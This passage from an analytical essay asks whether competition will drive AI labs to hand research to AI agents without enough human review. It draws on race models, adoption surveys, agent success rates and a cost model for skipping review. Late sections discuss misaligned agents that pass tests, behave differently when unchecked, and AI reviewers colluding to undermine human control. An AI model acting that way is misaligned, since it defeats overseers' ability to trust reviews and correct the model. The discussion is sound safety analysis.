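or at full safety if μ is at least as large as en. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it has little success of its own to endanger by cutting corners. Less enmity makes every team more careful, and so does a higher μ, because capability then matters more to the outcome than risk-taking does.

Information has a less obvious effect. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and e = 1.

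| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. The leader can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. At e = 1, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1 and makes disaster 90% likely. This result is the clearest formal version of the claim that a close rival makes a lab drop its checks.

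Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. When μ and e are both low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can undermine trust and so make it harder to agree to slow down. Their model doesn't include such agreements or let teams wait.

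*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they learn how to make it safer. In the model, a close race is more dangerous only under some conditions. If the two states are moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is not far behind, it cuts corners to try to gain an advantage, and the risk to both falls once it catches up. If labs behaved this way, a frustrated lab in second or third place would be a greater worry than two labs running level. How far the model applies to labs is uncertain, since companies may not fear one another's success as hostile states do.

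Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it, because competitors respond by using riskier versions. The two-lab game can reproduce this. At L = 300 both labs stay cautious and there is no disaster risk. Suppose better monitoring then cuts each delegating lab's risk of causing a disaster from 10% to 7%. Delegating now adds at most 21 to a lab's expected losses and still brings in 23.7, so both labs delegate. The chance of a disaster rises from zero to 13.5%, and each lab's expected payoff falls from 50 to about 9.5. Partial safety improvements are the dangerous ones here because they make delegation worthwhile while it is still risky. If the risk fell to 1% per lab, the overall chance of a disaster would drop to about 2%.

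### Whether the payoffs form a race

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects that people who describe AI as an arms race have not shown that going fast is in anyone's interest. Her argument is about whether to build dangerous AI at all, a larger decision than how much research to delegate, but it has the same structure for both decisions.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, weapons cost 1 to build and a player with more weapons takes 10 from the other, so each player builds regardless of what the other does. In what Grace calls a suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to build. In the third game, there is a 50% chance of that disaster if anyone builds. If the other player holds back, a player expects −1 from building and 0 from holding back. If the other player builds, a player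 expects −6 from building too and −10 from holding back. Each player therefore does best to copy the other, as do the two labs when L is between 237 and 263.

She adds that one side's safety work can help the other, a possibility missing from the two-lab game. In one of her numerical examples, the rival puts all its effort into speed. The player's best choice is still to devote itself entirely to safety, even though this gives up any chance of finishing first. Half the value of its safety work passes to the rival, and the player is better off if the rival wins with a half-safe AI than if the player wins with an unsafe one. A lab that published its methods for checking agents might be in this position if its rivals used them.

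*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the risk of losing control of AI stops the race from being a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a side that builds alone wins unless it loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. But if a rival builds, building is still the better reply unless disaster is certain, because only the winner's AI matters in the model and joining the race therefore adds no danger.

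That assumption fits delegation poorly, because a misaligned agent could also escape or do damage from inside the losing lab. Every lab that delegates would then add to the risk. In the discussion below the post, its author accepts that if a losing lab's AI can also cause the disaster, restraint can become the best choice whatever the rival does. The two-lab game gives the same result above 263.

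Labs behave as though they were racing, but Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that this doesn't show racing is their best option. Chess champions may play one another furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She directs the argument at companies that use the race to justify imposing risks on other people, because that justification requires racing to be their best option.

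The prediction that competition will cause excessive delegation could still be right if the labs misjudge the payoffs. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an undated essay on a personal website, says that payoffs "only have to be believed" by the people who decide. If L is really 500 but both labs think it is 100, both delegate, and each can expect −45 instead of 50. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose reasons for thinking that a treaty would collapse in a tight race include "the fear that others will act on this incentive."

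However, a lab can do worse by following a rival that delegates. If it knows L is 500, it can expect −23.7 if it stays cautious while its rival delegates and −45 if it delegates too, so it would delegate only if it misjudged the danger. In the range where labs do best to match each other, a rival's misjudgment is enough to make a lab delegate. At L = 250, a lab should delegate if it thinks its rival is more than about 53% likely to do so, and at L = 240 the threshold is about 13%. Grace similarly concedes that holding back in the hope of mutual restraint may make little sense if the other side is mistaken and racing anyway, unless the two are also talking.

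If two labs promise each other to be cautious but each would delegate regardless of what the other did, the promise needs enforcement, because both have a reason to break it. If each wants to match the other, they mainly need a way to check that the other is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman think states are in this second position, which they call a trust dilemma. Companies face an extra obstacle because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from working together on safety, even where that fear is unfounded. He proposes that the US government give legal protection to joint testing, the sharing of incident reports and agreements to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold.

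## The argument from slow adoption of new technology

In the two-lab game, a lab can switch to full delegation as soon as its agents are good enough. Earlier technologies took much longer to change how organizations work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, apply that history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest economic effects will take decades. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

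The essay is mostly about the economy as a whole, so its relevance to delegation depends on whether the same limits hold inside labs.

### Four processes with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a coding assistant. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes with changes to laws or to the structure of firms. A company can release a product to everyone at once, but users still need time to change their habits and learn where it fails.

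Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or the mistreatment of children. Most of these systems use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute much of the lag to safety concerns, because nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it might be used. Caution may not be the only reason, since a simple model can predict about as well as a complex one when an agency has only a small table of records.

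Tests can overstate how well a model will work in practice. For example, the software company Epic built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In past records, this often meant that the doctor already suspected sepsis, so the model was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. A useful warning has to come before the prescription, when the model doesn't have that information.

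Regulation slows adoption further in fields like medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration supervises devices. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar rules wherever AI enters a new high-stakes field. They cite the curbs on automated trading that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.

The risk of serious errors also slows the learning that would make a product reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem with agents that book travel or serve customers. Much of the knowledge in an organization is also unwritten,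 so an agent may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

Even where errors do little harm, many people can adopt a technology but use it only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. According to the survey paper, generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that opening a free chatbot is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer, and that the computer might have spread faster if adoption were measured in hours of use.

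### Why electric factories took forty years

The essay's main historical example is electrification, which it takes from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) estimates that electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

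Factories had to change before electricity could help them much. A steam-powered factory sent power from a central engine through heavy rotating shafts and belts, and the building had to be strong enough to support them. Many owners first used electricity for group drive, in which one motor turned a section of shafting that powered several machines. This let them keep the old building and most of its equipment, but most of the old limitations remained.

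Later factories used unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains how much this changed factories. Managers no longer had to place machines along a shaft, so they could arrange them in the order materials moved through the plant. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

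The gains came late. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

The reasons David and Wright give for the delay apply unevenly to AI. Before the 1920s, owners often had a steam-powered plant that still worked and wasn't worth scrapping. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–1917. A company that wants to give work to AI agents may need to redesign jobs and procedures, but it doesn't need to wait for a building to wear out. The history of electrification is therefore stronger evidence that firms will have to reorganize than that reorganizing will take forty years.

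Changes in the labor market contributed to the surge, along with redesigned factories. Wars and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had new reasons to keep experienced workers and use their time well. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other.

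### Why the benefits can be hard to see

Official statistics can make a new technology look useless while firms are preparing to use it. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and productivity appears to drop by 10% because the statistics count the ten workers' pay but not the value of the procedures they are creating.

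If the new procedures later raise output to 115 with the same workforce, measured productivity rises by 28%. This overstates the gain if the redesign was worth ten units in the first year, because total output that year was really 100 and has since grown by 15%. The productivity J-curve is named for this dip and subsequent steep rise in measured productivity.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this process and applies the model to American data. After adjusting for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software, it finds that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures indicated. This means that a few years of flat productivity figures cannot show whether a technology has slow benefits or few benefits. The result is about computers in general, so it doesn't establish that firms are building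 up similar hidden value with AI now.

### What ordinary firms report

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey tracks AI use at American firms in the most detail. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups and surveys about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. Businesses report whether they used AI in the previous two weeks.

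In November 2025 the bureau widened this question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, which also covers tasks such as drafting emails. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by early 2026. Most of that increase probably comes from the new wording, so only answers to the same question can show a trend. The figures below come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

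| Two-week period ending | Share of US employers using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% |
| 19 April 2026 | 19.8% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |

The share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in just under eleven months. If it kept rising at that pace, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from supplying less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery to supplying half of it. But this comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm counts as an AI user if it used AI once in two weeks, while the factory figure measures how much of the power came from electricity.

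Later survey rounds are harder to compare because the bureau changed the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after an order from President Trump. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new wording caused these changes. In the next round, the share answering yes was 25.0%.

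Adoption also varies with a firm's size and industry. By October 2026, Willison's average of recent survey rounds put AI use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 39.7% of firms in the information sector and about 14% in retail used AI in early May. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the bureau, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

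Firms used to adopt AI more slowly than they expected. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter within six months. The share actually grew by 14%. More recent plans have been accurate. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

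Other measures show much higher use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the roughly 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Some of these people may be using it without their employer's knowledge, and large firms employ many people but each counts only once in the Census figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure appears to be based on data from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may not be typical of all firms.

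The benefit firms get from AI is a better test of the slow-adoption argument than the number that have tried it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms actively used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

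A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses found a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. The 2,473 owners surveyed had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they do not represent small businesses generally and are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

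These results fit the slow-adoption argument well, at least for ordinary firms. They are weaker evidence about capable agents, because the executives were looking back over three years, and such agents hardly existed for much of that time. Executives may also not notice time that their employees save. But it would be surprising if AI had already transformed most workplaces and nine in ten executives had missed it.

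### What would change Cotra's or Narayanan's mind

Cotra and Narayanan debated the argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Asterisk magazine, April 2025). They tried to find observations that would favour one of their views over the other.

Narayanan thinks AI has to learn many tasks inside real organizations, where mistakes have serious consequences. He said it would be strong evidence against this view if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy, open-ended work. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. If a general personal assistant worked well without special preparation by 2025 or 2026, that would also shift his view a lot.

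Cotra gave fewer tests of her own view. She described a range of possibilities, from a single brilliant algorithm to a world in which AI needs billions of examples for each job. She hopes the truth is near the data-heavy end, because harms would then appear on a small scale first and people would have many chances to respond. Evidence that each new job needs extensive real-world data would therefore support Narayanan's view. She had looked for a good measure of how quickly models learn something new but hadn't found one, since outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

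Narayanan and Cotra also disagree about reliability. Narayanan thinks agents will probably take a long time to become dependable, although he accepts that this isn't logically necessary. Cotra suspects that much of their unreliability comes from lacking a couple of abilities, especially the ability to notice and correct their own errors. If so, an agent that gained these abilities could become reliable at many tasks at once, and a record of slow adoption would be a poor guide to later adoption.

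Cotra proposed the test most relevant to delegation. She asked Narayanan to imagine having complete access to AI companies' internal records and finding that staff were rapidly deferring to AI across many areas, with AI systems working at the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He also supported rules that would make such information available.

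### Buyers of AI and makers of AI

Cotra mainly objects that AI companies may change long before their customers do. She worries most about companies that use AI almost entirely to speed up research on better AI, while putting only enough effort into products to keep investors interested. Surveys of shops and hospitals would reveal little about such companies. She thinks Narayanan is asking when AI will reach even the most cautious users, while she is asking where it could first have explosive consequences.

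Narayanan thinks this path is unlikely because he believes much of AI's learning has to happen through real use. He agreed that companies would like to put little effort into products, but thought they had been forced to put in more than they hoped. He also said the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies." That prediction could be right even if labs delegated nearly all their research, so it does not contradict the claim that labs will delegate too much.

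Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the essay that the automation of AI research will probably increase gradually, without a sudden moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. They point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They allow that self-improvement might speed up the development of methods without limit, but say their argument about slow effects on society would still hold.

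One reason to expect diminishing returns from automated research is that fields often crowd around popular ideas, as AI did when it neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations across 241 subjects, found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A lab whose agents produced thousands of small variations on the same design might gain less than its volume of experiments suggests. This could limit the value of delegation, although agents that searched more widely than people do might increase it.

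Most of the causes of slow adoption look weaker inside a lab. A hospital tool may need a regulator's approval, but a lab can generally let an agent run trials on the lab's own chips without asking anyone. The agent's developers and users work for the same company and can fix the agent's failures directly. Labs are also young and technically skilled, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more. A lab still has to reorganize its work, since a team built around people writing code may not be ready to supervise hundreds of agents.

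Rerunning a flawed small trial, such as one of those in the attention comparison, costs a lab little, but mistakenly starting a full training run costs far more. So if the slow-adoption argument is right, we should expect labs to delegate small trials early and the authorization of large runs much later, even if an agent can do both.

Narayanan and Kapoor share part of the concern about competition. They say that requiring a person to approve every action usually either makes approval a formality or leaves the system unable to compete with a less safe one. They prefer other controls, such as monitoring, limits on what an agent can access, and automatic stops. They expect business incentives to favour control in most cases, but they acknowledge that mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies cut safety to compete while others bore the cost, until regulation made the companies bear more of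 it.

They worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications without enough oversight. That distinction is hard to maintain when the application is AI research, because a lab that assigns agents to build its next model is both developing a method and deploying an application. The lab can do this without waiting for customers to change how they work.

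## The argument that unreliable delegation costs a laboratory more than it gains

A lab can use agents for its own research without asking anyone, but it may choose not to. Agents make mistakes, and a lab that builds on a mistake loses the time it hoped to save. If the time lost exceeds the time saved, competition would limit delegation instead of driving it. A lab that wants to win would keep people on any work that agents do badly, because otherwise a rival that used its agents more selectively would overtake it.

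Self-interest keeps a laboratory from delegating research to AI agents only when delegation would do it more harm than good, so this restraint lasts only as long as the agents are unreliable. Slow habits can delay delegation even when the laboratory would benefit from it.

### Poorly controlled AI as bad business

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces. Poorly controlled AI, they write, will be "too error prone to make business sense." They accept that companies will be tempted to delegate more. People spend much of their effort around an AI system on specifying tasks and checking results, so a company can save time by letting the system handle a larger job from start to finish. But a system that does more by itself is harder to follow and control, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this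 risk will naturally discourage companies from giving up too much control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though they thought it too early to tell how much its attitude to safety would hurt the company. They believe that safety helped cause commercial success in this industry.

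Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. Cruise is the most convincing case because losing its licence clearly caused it to fall behind. But that depended on a regulator, and no regulator licenses the agents a lab uses internally. People also see a crash on a public road, but they may not notice a corrupted dataset inside a lab.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for another exception besides the industries in which companies cut safety at other people's expense. A company might be so powerful that it could do catastrophic damage before it went bankrupt.

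In his debate with Cotra, Narayanan argued that agents work better in some areas than others largely because of how much harm an error does. As the two discussed, an agent that writes a research report can be more useful than one that shops online, because it doesn't take actions where a mistake could do much harm. AI research involves both kinds of work, since a lab can throw away a bad draft but can't recover the computing power used on a bad training run.

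### When skipping review pays

The speed-up formula used earlier treats all finished work as correct. Accounting for errors makes the self-interest argument precise. In the earlier example, people keep a fifth of the work, and a ten-day cycle shrinks to 2.8 days, or 0.28 of a human-only cycle. Suppose that fifth consists of reviewing the agents' work. Without the review, the cycle takes one day, or 0.1 of a human-only cycle.

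Now suppose a flaw sometimes gets through and later costs the lab c human-only cycles to find and repair. With review, this happens in 2% of cycles. Without review, it happens with probability q. The expected cost of a cycle is then

with review: 0.28 + 0.02c

without review: 0.1 + qc

Skipping review produces a net benefit if q is below 0.02 + 0.18/c. These numbers are invented, but the threshold's fall as c rises does not depend on their exact values.

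| Later cost of a flaw (c) | Expected cost with review | Skipping review pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cycles | 0.29 | 38% |
| 1 cycle | 0.30 | 20% |
| 5 cycles | 0.38 | 5.6% |
| 20 cycles | 0.68 | 2.9% |

Skipping review saves 1.8 days however serious a flaw turns out to be. If a flaw in a small trial wastes ten days, the lab can tolerate flaws in almost a fifth of its unreviewed cycles. If the flaw spoils a larger run and wastes fifty days, the lab can tolerate flaws in only about 5.6% of them. Even if the agents worked instantly, that threshold would rise only to 6%, so a lab that wants to remove review safely has to make its agents more reliable.

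These losses also change the two-lab game. Suppose unreviewed work has a flaw rate of 10% and each flaw sets a lab back five cycles. A lab that skips review then has an expected time of 0.6 per cycle, against 0.38 for a rival that keeps it. The lab that skips review has a 39% chance of winning, compared with 50% if it had kept review. If the race depends on the square of each lab's speed, its chance falls to 29%. When small advantages decide the race, labs have a stronger reason to delegate to agents that make no errors, but they also lose more by delegating badly.

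Agents that are barely good enough also give a lab little reason to skip review. With a flaw rate of 5%, a lab that skips review against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52%. If the prize is worth 100 and skipping review adds a 10% risk of disaster, skipping is worthwhile only if the lab would lose less than about 20 in a disaster. That threshold was 237 when the agents' work had no flaws.

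### How often agents fail at research

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article about the report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments.

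| Type of task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

A lab that followed its own interest would treat the jobs at the top and bottom of this list very differently. However, the lowest success rate, 25%, counts only tasks that agents completed alone, so the "75% failure rate" in the subheading of *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) may include tasks that succeeded once a person stepped in. The rise since March may also exaggerate how much the agents improved, because OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus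 agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a researcher could do a task in three hours, but instead has an agent try it, checks the result, and redoes the task if the agent failed. At a 46% success rate, this saves the researcher time on average if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. At 25%, the limit is 45 minutes. The self-interest argument therefore implies that labs will delegate work that is quick to check, without waiting for agents to become reliable.

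Some of the agents' work is slow to check. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before they could scale it up. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Yet in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. These researchers work for a company that sells such models, and they can choose which tasks to delegate. Their answers suggest that selective delegation is worthwhile, but agents may still do badly on the tasks that researchers keep for themselves.

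Agents look much less dependable if a lab needs them to succeed most of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR's benchmark for tasks of about four hours. A lab that used benchmark results to decide how much autonomy to give its agents could therefore give them more than its own interests justified.

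### Handing over a whole project

In most of these tasks, a person had already defined the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take over an entire project. They obtained two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for chips and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answer because the original findings weren't public. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

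The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions similar to the human authors', then discarded them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

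The agents also had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. Across dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Automated review detected problems fairly well in this case, but the agents didn't respond to them effectively.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original software caused them. But the test covered only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also coauthors, summarized the results in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, under the title *AI agents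 can't yet do open-ended AI research*. OpenAI has since released more capable models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

The study still supports the self-interest argument well for open-ended projects. A lab that delegated either question would have lost six days and several thousand dollars, and received a paper that took an expert days to grade. It would have little reason to delegate such work to the same agents again. But the reviewers saw these failures at once. The study does not show how often agents produce convincing work with a serious flaw that competent reviewers miss.

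### Flaws that never reach the lab's accounts

The strongest reply to the self-interest argument is that a lab counts only the part of c, the later cost of a flaw, that it expects to bear itself. If nobody notices the flaw, or if other people bear the harm, the lab treats c as close to zero. Skipping review then seems worthwhile however high q is, because the lab sees the time it saves but not the damage.

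Suppose a flaw costs the lab one cycle and costs everyone else the equivalent of four. The lab gains by skipping review once the flaw rate falls below 20%, but if it had to bear all the harm, it would wait until the rate fell below 5.6%. A self-interested lab would therefore review the work of agents with a flaw rate of 30%, but not of agents with a rate of 10%. As agents improve, their flaw rate passes through the range between 20% and 5.6%, where a lab that acts in its own interest by removing review exceeds the prudent level of delegation.

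A flaw can also do the lab a lot of harm without anyone tracing it back to the agents. If an agent filters training data badly, the lab may see only that its next model is a little worse than it hoped. In the earlier case, 10% of unreviewed work was flawed and each flaw set the lab back five cycles. Suppose the lab traces only one flaw in ten. The work then appears to take 0.15 cycles without review and 0.29 with it. It actually takes 0.6 and 0.38, so the lab would believe that skipping review had nearly doubled its speed when it had slowed the lab down by more than a third.

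People who work closely with AI can misjudge how much it helps them. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in code they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown finding is now out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025. METR's follow-up the next year suggested a speed-up, although its estimate was unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The developers' misjudgment remains relevant because the argument assumes that a lab can tell whether delegating helps it.

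Competition could correct a lab that was slowing itself down without knowing it, since a more careful rival would pull ahead. The correction would take time, and the lab would still have to work out why it was losing. If every lab had removed the same checks, there would be no careful rival to compare with.

### Agents that look trustworthy

These errors are accidents, and a lab can in principle measure them. Cotra's main concern is a misaligned agent that does excellent work and passes its tests. The lab would see hardly any errors from such an agent, and the better it performed, the stronger the business case would be for not reviewing its work.

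A long clean record is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it appears. If a lab checks 1,000 pieces of an agent's work and finds no flaw, it can ordinarily be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 0.3%. This holds only if the checker can recognize the flaw and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A misaligned agent that understood its situation might violate both conditions. Even a 0.3% chance is too high for a disaster that would set the lab back the equivalent of 1,000 cycles, because the expected loss is three cycles and skipping review saves only 0.18 cycles.

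Narayanan and Cotra agree that competition will push companies to defer to AI once it is good enough, but they disagree about how soon that will happen and how dangerous it will be. In their debate, Cotra described a world where people are chief executives on paper but have to let AI make the decisions because every other company does. Narayanan replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world." He compared this to how companies now need the internet to compete, but he expected the change to take decades and wasn't sure that it was a safety risk.

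Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about whether smaller failures would come before larger ones. Narayanan expects dangers to grow gradually enough for people to build defences. If no warning came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people had done too little of the right measurement. Cotra is unsure that AI systems can keep one another in check, because misaligned systems might cooperate to undermine human control. If they did, a lab that replaced human reviewers with AI reviewers could see its recorded flaw rate fall while the real danger increased.

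### What self-interest can still restrain

A lab can estimate how many flaws it is missing. Reviewing a random tenth of its cycles would take an average of 0.018 cycles per cycle run, instead of 0.18 for reviewing them all, and would show roughly how often the agents make mistakes that its reviewers can recognize. The lab could also insert known errors into the agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. A lab that wants to win has good reason to do both, since otherwise it can't tell whether it is making fast progress or accumulating undiscovered mistakes. The argument therefore survives the reply for ordinary errors that mainly harm the lab, provided the lab checks for them.

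The argument is strongest for work where agents fail often and the failures soon become obvious. Kirgis and colleagues' results indicate that choosing and directing open-ended research is work of this kind. OpenAI reported that by August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents at the company wrote. This is what one would expect if the argument were right, although deliberate caution or habits that are slow to change could produce the same pattern.

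If the argument is right, a lab that follows its own interest should restore checks after losing money, time or reputation to a failure, even if its rivals carry on. It should respond less to harm that falls on others, unless regulators, courts or customers penalize it. If a lab cuts back on delegation only after public incidents, that would support the business case for control but also show its limits.

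The drawbacks of unreliable delegation won't restrain a lab for long if its agents keep improving at the tasks where it can see them fail. Developers first fix the errors they notice, so a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones they don't notice. The measured flaw rate could then fall low enough to make skipping review seem worthwhile, even though the actual rate is still much too high to justify it.

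## Do AI laboratories adopt slowly too? What has been delegated so far

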